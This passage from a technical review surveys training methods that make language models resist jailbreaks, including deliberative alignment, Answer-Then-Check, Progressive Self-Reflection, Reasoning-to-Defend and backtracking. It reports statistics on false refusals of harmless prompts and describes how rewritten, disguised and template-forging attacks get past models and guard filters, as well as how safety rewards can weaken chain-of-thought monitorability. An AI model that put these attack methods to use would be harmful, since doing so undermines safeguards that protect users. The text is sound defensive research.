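| Attacks collected against o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Attacks collected against deep research | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

On StrongREJECT, o1 falls short of a perfect score by about a fifth as much as GPT-4o does. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, yet it did no better than GPT-4o, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that size alone doesn't solve the problem. The comparison can't show how much of o1's gain comes from deliberative alignment, because o1 also differs from the other two models in its general training and in how much it computes before answering.

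OpenAI says o1 gives fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals, but the evidence is weaker for false refusals. The o1 card reports XSTest scores of 0.94 for o1 and 0.924 for GPT-4o, a difference of four prompts out of 250. The later card reports lower scores for both models and a gap of three points.

The comparison also depends on which version of GPT-4o OpenAI used. On the difficult disallowed requests, GPT-4o scored 0.713 in the o1 card and 0.83 in the later card, while o1 scored 0.92 in both, so o1's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. On prompts that combine text and images, o1 had a lower rate of false refusals than GPT-4o (4% versus 52%) but a higher rate of unsafe replies (4% versus 1%).

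Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that people designed the jailbreaks in these tests to beat models that don't deliberate, and attackers who study how o1 reasons may find others that work. OpenAI collected the attacks in the last two rows of the table while testing newer systems that do reason, the model o3-mini and the research agent deep research. On these attacks, o1 still did better than GPT-4o, but it gave unsafe replies to about a third of the prompts. o3-mini gave unsafe replies to 74% of the attacks that testers had developed against it. That figure overstates its general weakness, because the set was built around its failures, but it shows that a model that reasons before answering can still give unsafe replies to attacks tailored to it.

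OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* breaks down refusal results by type of harm for o1 and OpenAI's next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. o3 matched o1's overall safety score of 0.92, and o4-mini scored 0.90. o3 did better than o1 on requests for self-harm instructions (1.00 against 0.85) but worse on threatening hate speech (0.82 against 0.91).

### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

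*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, by Pathmanathan and Huang, examines what remains in a model after deliberative alignment. They paired each of seven open reasoning models, as teachers, with each of six smaller models without reasoning training, as students, for a total of 42 pairs. Each teacher wrote policy-based reasoning for a set of about 41,000 prompts, and each student learned from the filtered results. Some students then went through reinforcement learning.

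Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but their students were not reliably safer. Weak teachers clearly reduced their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost about half its score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

The main finding was that whether a student's reply to a harmful prompt was safe depended partly on chance. When eight replies were sampled for each prompt instead of one, more than half were safe for a large share of the prompts on which a student had failed. The students had learned to reason about safety, and even their unsafe replies usually contained reasoning in the teacher's style.

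Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the unsafe replies came from the student as it was before this training, the base model. They first measured how far the trained model's predictions moved away from the base model's over the L tokens of a prompt and reply:

D = (1/L) Σₗ KL( G_trained(· | t₍<l₎) ‖ G_base(· | t₍<l₎) )

Unsafe replies had a lower D on average, which means that the trained model was behaving more like its old self when it wrote them. The pattern was noisy, since only some tokens in a reply matter for safety. A cleaner signal came from the models' internal activations. They fed the same prompt and reply to both models and compared the activations h at the last token:

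similarity = (h_trained · h_base) / (‖h_trained‖ ‖h_base‖)

Unsafe replies again looked more like the base model's, which suggested a simple remedy of generating eight replies and returning the one least like the base model's. This needs no guard model, but takes eight times as much generation and requires a copy of the base model.

| Way of choosing among eight replies | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
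|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% |
| The model's most confident reply | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% |
| Largest D | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% |
| Lowest similarity | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| Lowest similarity, after reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |

The figures are relative reductions in attack success on three jailbreak benchmarks, so a 28.2% reduction would lower a 20% success rate to about 14%. Negative figures mean that attacks succeeded more often. Picking the reply in which the model was most confident made safety much worse, although this method can help with mathematics problems.

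The remedy also makes the model somewhat less capable. Before reinforcement learning, scores fell by 7.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 11.4% on a general knowledge test. After it, the drops were 5.3% and 9.7%. Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss minimal, which seems to understate it. Choosing by D lowered scores far more, by about 30% and 36% before reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't remove the problem, since choosing among replies still helped afterwards. *Beyond SFT* does find that the reinforcement-learning model was more certain about what to write next than the fine-tuned models at the words where a model pauses to reconsider. But a model can be more certain at those points and still not be reliably safe.

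Deliberative alignment reduced the success of attackers who rewrite the prompt after each failure, but choosing among eight replies added almost no further protection. With ordinary instruction training, these attacks succeeded 68% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 88% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Deliberative alignment cut the rates to 18% and 68%. Choosing among eight replies left Qwen's rate at 18% and lowered Llama's to 66%.

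These results may not carry over to o1. The students were small, and Pathmanathan and Huang trained them through adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged, which may make it easier for old behaviour to survive. OpenAI trained a capable reasoning model on reasoning written by a model of the same kind, so there was no gap between teacher and student. The measurements also share a weakness with Kim and colleagues' test, because the same guard model filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final replies. Still, o1 also began as a model trained only to help, and Pathmanathan and Huang's work gives a reason to test such models with many samples per prompt.

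### Judging a reply that the model hasn't written

In OpenAI's example, o1 judges the decoded request and predicts that a reply would give instructions for wrongdoing, without writing any payment advice in its chain of thought. This is easy to predict because the user mentions hiding from the police. Without that remark, the decoded text would be an ordinary question about payment methods, and whether a reply was harmful would depend on its contents. A model that judges only the request and a planned reply has to predict those contents, whereas a model using Answer-Then-Check can read them in a draft.

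## Answer-Then-Check: drafting the answer privately before judging it

Answer-Then-Check trains a model to write a short version of its answer in hidden reasoning and judge it against the safety policy before replying. Cao and colleagues, of ByteDance and Hong Kong Baptist University, presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They reason that harm is easier to spot in a reply than in a disguised request, because a reply useful to the attacker must contain the harmful material.

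In one of the paper's examples, a self-described marketing researcher asks how people have got sexually explicit photos past Facebook's filters. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B begins to refuse, then lists techniques anyway. After training, the same model drafts a summary that plainly lists ways round the filters, decides that the draft breaks the policy and refuses. Its reasoning is less sound than its decision, because it cites a rule against erotic content and attributes to the draft a mention of explicit photos that appears only in the request.

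Drafting an answer can also show that an alarming-sounding request is harmless. When a user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, the STAIR-DPO model refused because the phrase might mean damaging the lights. The Answer-Then-Check model drafted a list of wall switches and dimmers, found nothing wrong with it and answered.

### The template

The model first writes a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would naturally give, even if the request is harmful. It then writes a safety analysis that names the most relevant rule and explains whether the summary breaks it. If the summary passes, the model writes the full answer. Otherwise it normally gives a fixed one-sentence refusal. Markers enclose the summary and the analysis, so a provider can remove both with a simple rule before the user sees the reply.

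A fixed sentence comes between the summary and the analysis: "But wait, let me check if the planning idea is safe." Every training example contains it, so the model learns to start a check after every draft without first having to detect a problem.

In the notation used earlier for o1, the model produces a draft d, a check c and an answer A from the prompt x with probability

P(d | x) · P(c | x, d) · P(A | x, d, c)

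o1's decoded text restated the request, whereas d outlines a reply to it, so the check can judge what the model was about to provide. The prompt x stays in view at every step, however, so a jailbreak can still affect the check.

### Making the training examples

To teach this pattern, Cao and colleagues needed drafts of harmful answers. Most models refuse to write these, so the team used Dolphin, a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers had left refusals and other safety training out of its fine-tuning data. An ordinary Qwen2.5-72B model answered the harmless requests. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, then classified every answer as safe or unsafe, and the team kept only harmful requests with unsafe answers and harmless requests with safe ones. Qwen2.5-72B summarized each remaining answer.

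Llama 3.3 70B wrote the safety analyses after being given the verdicts. For a harmful request, it was told that the draft violated a particular policy, given the policy's text and asked for an explanation. For a harmless request, it was given a list of 14 policy categories, told that the draft violated none of them and asked why. A final filter removed analyses whose reasoning contradicted their conclusion. A model trained on these examples therefore learns to justify verdicts that came from the dataset's labels and from Llama Guard, and it can learn the mistakes in either.

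Most of the requests came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 plain and disguised prompts. The team added prompts from three automated jailbreak methods, running each method on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. A model that saw disguises only on harmful requests might learn to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak.

After filtering, the dataset, called ReSA, had 80,426 examples:

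| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12,412 | 16,179 |
| Disguised requests | 22,763 | 29,072 |

Producing them took only general-purpose language models, whereas deliberative alignment starts from a reasoning model.

### A reward for safe drafts

The team also trained a version with reinforcement learning, using the prompts without the example replies. For each prompt the model writes eight replies, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Let S(d) and S(A) equal 1 when Llama Guard finds the draft or the answer safe, H equal 1 when the answer is not a refusal, and F equal 1 when the reply has the right format. The reward depends on the type of prompt:

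- Harmful requests: 0.45·S(d) + 0.45·S(A) + 0.1·F
- Harmless requests in the safety dataset: 0.225·S(d) + 0.225·S(A) + 0.45·H + 0.1·F
- Ordinary questions: 0.5·H + 0.5·F

For ordinary questions, the right format is a direct answer with no draft or check.

The term S(d) changes the method considerably. A model that drafts a harmful answer, catches it and refuses has followed the pattern in the fine-tuning examples, but it earns only 0.55, while a model that drafts something safe and then refuses earns 1. The training prompt also includes an instruction to write a safe draft.

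### Results on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

Cao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, first as written and then under seven sets of jailbreaks. Four of the attacks adapt to the target model's replies. Three judges scored the answers: Llama Guard, StrongREJECT's own scoring model and HarmBench's classifier. The table gives Llama's average scores over all eight conditions and the share of harmless prompts it answered across three test sets.

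| Defence | Llama Guard | StrongREJECT scorer | HarmBench classifier | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.653 | 93.3% |
| Llama Guard as a filter | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.871 | 92.5% |
| Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak's direct replies | 0.717 | 0.807 | 0.849 | 92.3% |
| STAIR-DPO | 0.820 | 0.889 | 0.946 | 77.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuned | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.958 | 95.0% |
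| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 96.8% |

Llama Guard supplied the safety reward in reinforcement learning, so a high score from it could mean that the model had learned to exploit its errors. The other two judges were not used in training, and they also gave the model high scores, 0.983 and 0.996, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation. However, the fine-tuned model's lead over STAIR-DPO falls from 8 points under Llama Guard to 3 under the StrongREJECT scorer and 1 under the HarmBench classifier. Its advantage over STAIR-DPO is clearer in false refusals.

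Qwen's results were similar. Its average under Llama Guard rose from 0.313 without a defence to 0.895 with fine-tuning and 0.984 with reinforcement learning.

### The same guard model as filter and judge

The filter in the second row of the table is the same Llama Guard model that was used as a judge, but it let through many answers that the judge then classified as harmful. The judge was given each answer with the plain request, while the filter had only the disguised request, because a deployed system never receives the plain one.

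The difference was large on one set of 313 jailbreak prompts, which an attacking model had developed against GPT-4o mini. Llama gave harmful answers to 203 of them. The filter stopped only about 35 of those answers, or 17%, and let 168 through. Some of that gap may be due to an overly strict judge. The team found that Llama Guard sometimes marked a flat refusal as unsafe when it appeared beside an openly harmful request. Still, the comparison suggests that disguising a request can mislead a checker that reads the finished answer, much as it misleads the model that wrote it.

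The fine-tuned model also had the disguised prompt in its context when it ran its check, but it gave harmful answers to only 32 of the same 313 prompts. A more recent guard model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, scored 0.883 on average across plain requests and three sets of jailbreaks, compared with 0.789 for Llama Guard and 0.963 for the fine-tuned model.

### Attackers who adapt

The fine-tuned model was weakest against an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. Under Llama Guard, its defence success rate was 0.697, up from 0.262 without training, which still left 95 harmful answers to 313 requests. Under the HarmBench classifier, the rate was 0.901, so the attack succeeded about 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the judge. Reinforcement learning raised the rate under Llama Guard to 0.968.

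These attackers saw only the visible part of each reply. They could learn that a prompt had failed, but not what the model had drafted or why the check had rejected it. That is realistic for a commercial service that hides the model's reasoning, but anyone who downloads the model can read all of that reasoning.

Cao and colleagues also tried an attack that uses a model's internals to optimise strings of text. On 50 requests, the fine-tuned Qwen scored between 0.96 and 1.00, depending on the judge. But they aimed the attack at the start of the hidden reasoning, where the draft begins, not at the verdict. Brown and colleagues' earlier results, in which attacks on the checker itself succeeded far more often, suggest that the choice of target matters.

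Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, report that defences which assess risks before answering fail against powerful jailbreaks unlike those in their training data. In a relevant extra test, Cao and colleagues used AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that builds a library of strategies, on 100 requests. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.87 under Llama Guard, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary model. However, the attack had developed its library against the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and the team kept the library fixed during the test. An attacker who built a library against the Answer-Then-Check model might do better.

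### Costs in refusals, ability and time

The average in the table's last column hides one increase in false refusals. After reinforcement learning, Llama answered 99.2% of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts, up from 93.6%. But its refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 0.8% to 4.0%, and Qwen's rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. Fine-tuning alone barely changed these figures, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the models more likely to refuse prompts simply for resembling jailbreaks.

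General ability fell slightly. Llama's average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge dropped from 61.9% to 59.8% with fine-tuning and to 57.6% with reinforcement learning. Qwen's fell from 78.0% to 75.5% and 76.1%, respectively. Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak's direct replies lowered the scores more, to 54.5% for Llama and 72.1% for Qwen.

The extra text also takes time. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen's replies grew from an average of 550 tokens to 911, and the run took 77 seconds instead of 58. On harmful requests, the trained model was faster, taking 46 seconds instead of 177, because the ordinary model often writes until it reaches the length limit once a jailbreak has succeeded. A typical service receives far more harmless requests than attacks, so the mathematics results are a better guide to how much text and time the method would add.

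### What drafting first adds

The main results reflect the combined effect of the prompts, policy analyses and template. To isolate the effect of the draft, Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment from the same set of prompts. Llama 3.3 70B again wrote the safety analyses, but this time it analysed only the request.

On two sets of jailbreaks, drafting an answer first cut the average attack success rate by about a third, from 10.0% for the model that judged the request to 6.7% for the model that drafted. False refusal rates were almost the same, at 7.1% with the draft and 7.6% without it.

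Most of the improvement came on the jailbreaks developed against GPT-4o mini, where the model gave 32 harmful answers when it drafted first and 48 when it didn't. On requests rewritten to be persuasive, the counts were 10 and 14. Differences of this size between two trained models could partly be due to chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about OpenAI's own models, because this version used neither examples written by a reasoning model nor reinforcement learning.

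Another experiment used only the 63,000 ReSA examples that came from WildJailbreak. Qwen trained on them averaged 0.755 under Llama Guard, compared with 0.649 for the model trained on WildJailbreak's 262,000 direct replies. The result suggests that the Answer-Then-Check format helps, although the draft isn't the only difference between the two sets, since GPT-3.5 wrote most of the direct replies.

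Adding the other 17,000 examples raised the score further, to 0.895. They came from three jailbreak methods that also appear in the test, so some of this gain comes from training on similar attacks. Scores also rose from about 0.74 to 0.85 on each of two attacks that were absent from training. But against an attack based on reusable templates, the model trained only on WildJailbreak drafts scored 0.751 under the HarmBench classifier, lower than the 0.994 scored by the model trained on direct replies.

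### Prompting without training

Cao and colleagues argue that just instructing a capable model to reflect doesn't give the same protection. They told two reasoning models from spring 2025 to consider, while reasoning, whether the user's input broke safety policies. On the same two sets of jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.760 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.802, well below the fine-tuned model's 0.933. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 27% of harmless prompts.

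A longer prompt that put safety ahead of helpfulness raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.353 to 0.800, but its false refusals rose from 7% to 19%. GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.430 to 0.788 with little change in false refusals.

All these prompts asked the model to judge the request rather than draft an answer and judge the draft, and none included the detailed policy. The experiment shows that simple reflection is weaker than the trained method, but it does not show how well a strong reasoning model would do if prompted to follow the Answer-Then-Check steps.

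Very little training data may be enough to teach those steps. With only 500 examples, Qwen's safety score averaged 0.89 across plain requests and three sets of jailbreaks, compared with 0.94 for the full dataset and 0.49 without training. Even 100 examples gave 0.88. The team calls the 500-example result comparable to the full one, although attacks succeeded 11% of the time instead of 6%. They also trained on the small sets for 15 passes instead of two, and this test left out the adaptive attacks, which the fine-tuned model handled worst.

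A plausible explanation is that Qwen could already recognise most harmful text and mainly had to learn when to check for it. If so, the small result supports the method's premise.

### When the check passes a harmful draft

Cao and colleagues counted how often the fine-tuned Llama wrote a harmful draft and then judged it safe. It did this on 8.0% of the jailbreaks developed against GPT-4o mini, 1.3% of the persuasive rewrites, 0.3% of the prompts that nest a request inside fiction, and none of the plain harmful requests. The average was 2.4%.

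Those percentages are shares of all prompts, including those with harmless drafts, so they are lower than the check's miss rate, which is the share of harmful drafts that it passed.

The check's misses also don't account for every harmful answer. Across the three sets of jailbreaks, the model gave 44 harmful answers, but the check passed only 30 harmful drafts, so at least 14 answers must have followed either a draft that Llama Guard considered safe or a check that correctly flagged the draft. One likely cause is that the draft, a summary of a few sentences, can leave out the details that make the full answer dangerous. The model doesn't check the full answer after writing it.

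Answer-Then-Check is based on the premise that the harmful intent hidden by a jailbreak becomes apparent once the model starts to answer, but in one failure the draft hid it too. The original request was about making a bomb more lethal, and the jailbreak recast it as a scene in a survival story. The model drafted a vague plan for improving a container as a means of defence, and the check found nothing about weapons or violence. The team regards this as an ambiguous case that might fool a person too.

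The safety scores of the drafts suggest that this may be fairly common. The fine-tuned model's drafts scored 0.62 for safety on plain harmful requests, where 1 is completely safe, and 0.78, 0.84 and 0.93 on the three sets of jailbreaks. Drafts were less openly harmful when the request was disguised, which is when the check most needs the harm to be visible. Some of these drafts may have been safe because the model chose a harmless reading of the prompt, so we can't tell from the scores alone how many concealed a harmful answer.

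### Harmful text in hidden reasoning

Fine-tuning deliberately teaches the Answer-Then-Check model to write harmful summaries, so its reasoning can contain unsafe details even when it works as intended and refuses in its final answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls this type of failure a leak. Evaluations that cover only final answers don't detect it.

A provider can remove the summary before showing the reply, and a summary of a few sentences usually gives an attacker less than a complete answer would. But the removal has to work every time, and it doesn't help when people run the model on their own computers.

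An attacker can also forge part of the reasoning by adding text to the prompt that imitates the template. When Cao and colleagues added forged sections to plain requests and three sets of jailbreaks, the fine-tuned Llama's average score fell from 0.963 to 0.927. Most of the drop came from the prompts developed against GPT-4o mini, where the attack success rate rose from 10% to 22%. Cao and colleagues suggest rejecting any prompt that contains the template's markers, which would take little compute and should stop exact copies. Someone running an open model could still insert the text directly into its reasoning.

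### Skipping the check on ordinary questions

To save time, the team trained an adaptive version that answers ordinary questions directly. They added 1,000 examples of everyday instructions answered without a draft or check. Qwen then took 62 seconds on the mathematics problems, close to the original 58.

Before drafting an answer, the adaptive model has to decide from the request alone whether a check is needed. Llama's average score across plain requests and three sets of jailbreaks was slightly lower with this approach, falling from 0.963 to 0.950. On the prompts developed against GPT-4o mini, attack success rose from 10% to 14%. That rise is what one would expect if the model sometimes skips the check when a harmful request is well disguised, but the scores don't show how often this happened.

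The reinforcement-learning version also decides whether to draft and check an answer. It is instructed to do so only if the question might break the policy, and its reward favours direct answers to ordinary questions.

### Supportive replies to self-harm requests

A flat refusal can be a poor response to someone who may be at risk. Cao and colleagues therefore included 524 self-harm requests in the dataset, 357 of them disguised, and replaced the fixed refusal with a supportive reply. To write replies to the disguised requests, they gave a language model both the disguised and plain versions so that it could respond to the underlying concern. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial help with a wider range of requests.

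The method's project page gives an example in which a user claims to be writing a crime novel and asks for a method of suicide. The trained model declines to describe one and offers to help convey the character's despair in other ways. It also tells the user they are not alone and urges anyone who is struggling to contact a mental health professional or a crisis line.

Two larger language models compared such replies with flat refusals on 153 disguised self-harm requests. They preferred the trained Llama's reply about 95% of the time and the trained Qwen's about 88% to 91% of the time. Flat refusals were easy to beat because they lack reassurance and advice, which were among the judging criteria. The judges also compared the trained models with untrained versions that refused only when a filter, Llama Guard, flagged their answer. They preferred the trained Llama 82% to 83% of the time and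 the trained Qwen 70% of the time.

The team presents supportive replies as something a filter can't provide, which is true only if the filter just blocks answers. A system could also send a flagged answer back for rewriting, as Kim and colleagues did with their cost model, and ask for a supportive reply.

### When the draft becomes safe

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated harmful drafts. The drafts' safety score rose from 0.62 to 0.99 on plain harmful requests and was at least 0.99 on all three sets of jailbreaks. Cao and colleagues treat this as solving the problem of harmful hidden text and suggest that a provider could show users the reasoning.

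It also means that the model with the best results no longer works as the premise describes. If the draft is safe, the model can't detect the user's intent by checking the draft for harm. It must have detected the danger earlier, while reading the request or writing the draft. During training, Llama Guard scored each draft alongside the plain request, so training rewarded the model for responding safely to intentions that the prompt concealed. This is closer to judging the request, as in deliberative alignment, than to drafting an answer and finding the harm in it.

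The jump from 0.905 to 0.993 is therefore good evidence for this form of reinforcement learning but weak evidence for drafting first. The paper doesn't report results for the two models needed to measure the draft's contribution: one trained with the same rewards on its answers but no draft, and one trained with a draft that earned no reward.

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses a similar reward for reasoning in general. A reply earns half a point if its reasoning identifies all the main risks in the request and another half if the reasoning contains nothing harmful. Even speculation about dangerous methods counts as harmful. Such rewards may make reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that optimisation pressure can reshape a chain of thought, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors as a possible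 cause of lost monitorability.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) made the opposite choice and rewarded a model for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. They had first tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 disguised harmful requests. The models' reasoning seldom became harmful, but when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. They argue that a model should learn to explore a dangerous reading of a request and then recover, much as it can recover from a wrong step in a math problem.

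For a harmful request, a moderation model gives harmfulness scores h(z) to the reasoning z and h(y) to the answer y. The rewards are

r(z) = min(h(z), 0.3) and r(y) = 1 − h(y)

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than necessary. In early attempts, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole reply. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to the part of the reply it was based on, and updated the model only on replies that still provided a training signal for answer safety.

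Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained with a reward on the final answer alone. When they replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text from another model, their model's answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety on two test sets, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the answer-only model. The moderation model that supplied the training reward also scored the answers in this last test, so the results may overstate the difference.

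## Checks made while the answer is being written

In Answer-Then-Check, the model writes a full draft, even a harmful one, before judging it. A model can instead check its text at intervals as it writes, and change how it continues as soon as it detects signs of harm.

### Progressive Self-Reflection

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, do this without training the model. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, pauses generation every 32 tokens and inserts a short question about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. The program then compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers. The text passes if

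P("harmless" | text so far, question) ≥ P("harmful" | text so far, question)

If the text passes the check, the program removes the question and the model continues writing. Otherwise, the program returns to the last point that passed, and the model writes something else or refuses.

In one example, a user asks how to steal from a shop:

1. The model agrees to help and begins a list, advising the user to pick small items that are easy to conceal.
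2. The program inserts the question. Without it, the model's five likeliest continuations are all shoplifting tips. With it, all five describe the text as harmful.
3. The model writes that the text is harmful and against the law, and refuses.

Both the verdict and the return to an earlier point matter here. The models in these tests always chose the most likely next token, so a model that resumed from the same text without the verdict would write the same list again.

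An answer of L tokens with a check every K tokens needs about L/K checks, so a 512-token answer checked every 32 tokens needs 16. If the model reread the answer from the beginning at every check, it would read 32 + 64 + … + 512 = 4,352 extra tokens. Storing earlier computation can avoid much of this rereading. Phan and colleagues varied the interval and measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that they combined with forced harmful openings. They also timed the model on 100 harmless conversation summaries.

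| Tokens between checks | Attack success | Time for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 507 s |
| 4 | 3.6% | 230 s |
| 16 | 4.7% | 155 s |
| 64 | 7.3% | 139 s |
| 256 | 10.8% | 137 s |

Checking every 16 tokens instead of every 256 more than halved attack success and took only 13% longer. Checking after every token reduced attack success slightly further but took over three times as long as checking every 16.

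The main tests kept the interval at 32 tokens and varied how many checks the program made before it stopped checking. The table shows attack success with no checks, one check, and checks until the end of the answer.

| Attack | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 77.5% → 11.1% → 5.9% | 44.4% → 6.8% → 3.2% |
| Optimised strings | 73.9% → 33.8% → 15.8% | 43.5% → 5.5% → 3.4% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 28.6% → 26.5% → 18.4% | 36.7% → 25.5% → 20.4% |
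| Requests disguised as code | 96.4% → 92.3% → 60.5% | 93.3% → 67.6% → 30.2% |
| Language games | 88.6% → 85.2% → 46.2% | 95.8% → 93.2% → 84.8% |

The method works well when the model recognises the text as harmful and poorly when the harm is disguised. But some apparent failures on another benchmark were harmless, including answers about legal tax shelters, which GPT-4o also gave.

On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the method let through 7.9% of the HEx-PHI attacks, compared with 9.4% for the best of six guard models, and it needed no second model in memory. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests barely changed, but those tests contain little that sounds dangerous, so they are a weak check for false refusals. Other researchers have since retested the method.

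To reduce the time spent on checks, Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks a request needs. With it, Llama took about 4,000 seconds on a set of harmless summaries, and 8% of attacks succeeded in a separate test with forced openings. With a single fixed check, the figures were 4,822 seconds and 10%. But the network predicts from the prompt and the first few tokens, which show little evidence of risk when a harmful request is well disguised.

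### Reasoning-to-Defend

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, train a model to check its own reasoning without an inserted question. After each step in its chain of thought, the model writes a marker that labels the step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. The marker stays in the text and influences what the model writes next, but no program reads it or deletes the step.

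In one example, the model receives a role-play request for ways to hurt people. It marks its first step for rethinking and labels as unsafe a step that mentions kinds of assault. It then turns to peaceful ways of resolving conflict, labels those steps safe, and refuses the request.

Training has two parts. In the first, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model writes labelled reasoning and answers for 52,000 ordinary instructions and 520 harmful requests. A guard model corrects the labels, and the student learns to reproduce the result by minimising

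L₁ = −E[log P(Y | X)]

where X is the request and Y contains the reasoning, markers and answer. The other part, contrastive pivot optimisation, trains the model to choose the right marker:

L₂ = −E[log σ(log P(m⁺ | X, Y) − log P(m⁻ | X, Y))]

Here m⁺ is the correct marker, m⁻ is its opposite, Y is the preceding text and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expression inside the outer logarithm equals P(m⁺)/(P(m⁺) + P(m⁻)), so L₂ depends only on the ratio of the two markers' probabilities. If the model assigns 60% to "unsafe" and 30% to "safe" after a harmful step, the loss is −ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.41. At 90% and 5%, it falls to about 0.05. Zhu and colleagues add L₁ and L₂ to form a single loss, so the two parts can run at the same time.

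The method was tested on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using attack prompts prepared in advance. The table shows attack success before and after training.

| Model | Rewriting by a second model | Optimised strings | Hand-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 52% → 1% | 36% → 2% | 46% → 4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 62% → 0% | 68% → 0% | 92% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% → 11% | 53% → 5% | 66% → 17% |
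| Vicuna-7B | 52% → 4% | 28% → 0% | 92% → 37% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 94% → 7% |

Results were less consistent on the 400 requests in HarmBench. Attacks in which a second model rewrote the request succeeded 56% of the time against Qwen2.5-14B before training and 17% after. For two Vicuna models, the success rates stayed at 16% and 21%.

The markers helped some models during training. Without them, the success rate of attacks on Vicuna-7B rose from 4% to 31% for rewritten prompts and from 37% to 82% for templates. Llama 3 did about as well without them on two of the three attacks.

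The model may not need to check each step when it answers. Zhu and colleagues cut off the trained QwQ's reasoning, which shortened its average reply from 358 words to 29. Attack success rose only to 8%, 1% and 16% on the three attacks, far below the rates before training. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from what the model learned in training rather than from the checks it writes out.

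The method caused few false refusals. After training, Qwen2.5-14B fully answered 4.8 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless prompts, and Zhu and colleagues report little change for Qwen2-7B and Mistral. General ability fell slightly in most models. Qwen2-7B, for example, dropped from 73.3% to 70.1% on a general knowledge test. QwQ's replies to the attacks became about a third as long, but a model that previously answered at once now takes longer because it has to write out its reasoning first.

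### Backtracking

Backtracking removes the unsafe steps that Reasoning-to-Defend leaves in place. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a reset marker when an answer turns unsafe. A program discards everything up to the marker, and the user receives only the new reply that follows. Like Cao and colleagues, they expected harm to be easier to recognise once the model had written some of it.

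The first stage of training minimises

−E[log P(r ⊕ y⁺ | x ⊕ u)] − E[log P(y⁺ | x)]

where x is the prompt, u an unsafe opening, r the reset marker, y⁺ a safe reply and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The first term teaches the model to reset after u and reply safely. The second teaches it to reply safely from the start. Because u appears only as context, this stage doesn't train the model to write it.

Fine-tuning alone had little effect, and Llama 3-8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful prompts. The team then trained on pairs of replies to encourage resets after unsafe text and discourage them after safe text. Llama now reset on 49.9% of the prompts, and its rate of unsafe answers was 1.5%, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 10.6% to 6.1%. Many of Llama's resets were probably false alarms, since the ordinary model gave so few unsafe answers.

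On these prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

A full reset can waste a lot of good text. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, give the example of pages of correct code thrown away because of one offensive comment. They trained models to specify how many tokens to delete. The reward is +1 for a clean answer or a successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for a needless deletion and −1 for a violation the model leaves in place.

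On Llama 3-8B, the success rate of attacks that place harmful text in the middle of an answer fell from 81% to 3%. Fine-tuning on examples of deletion had already cut it to 5%, so reinforcement learning added little on this test.

### Self-ReSET: practising on the model's own mistakes

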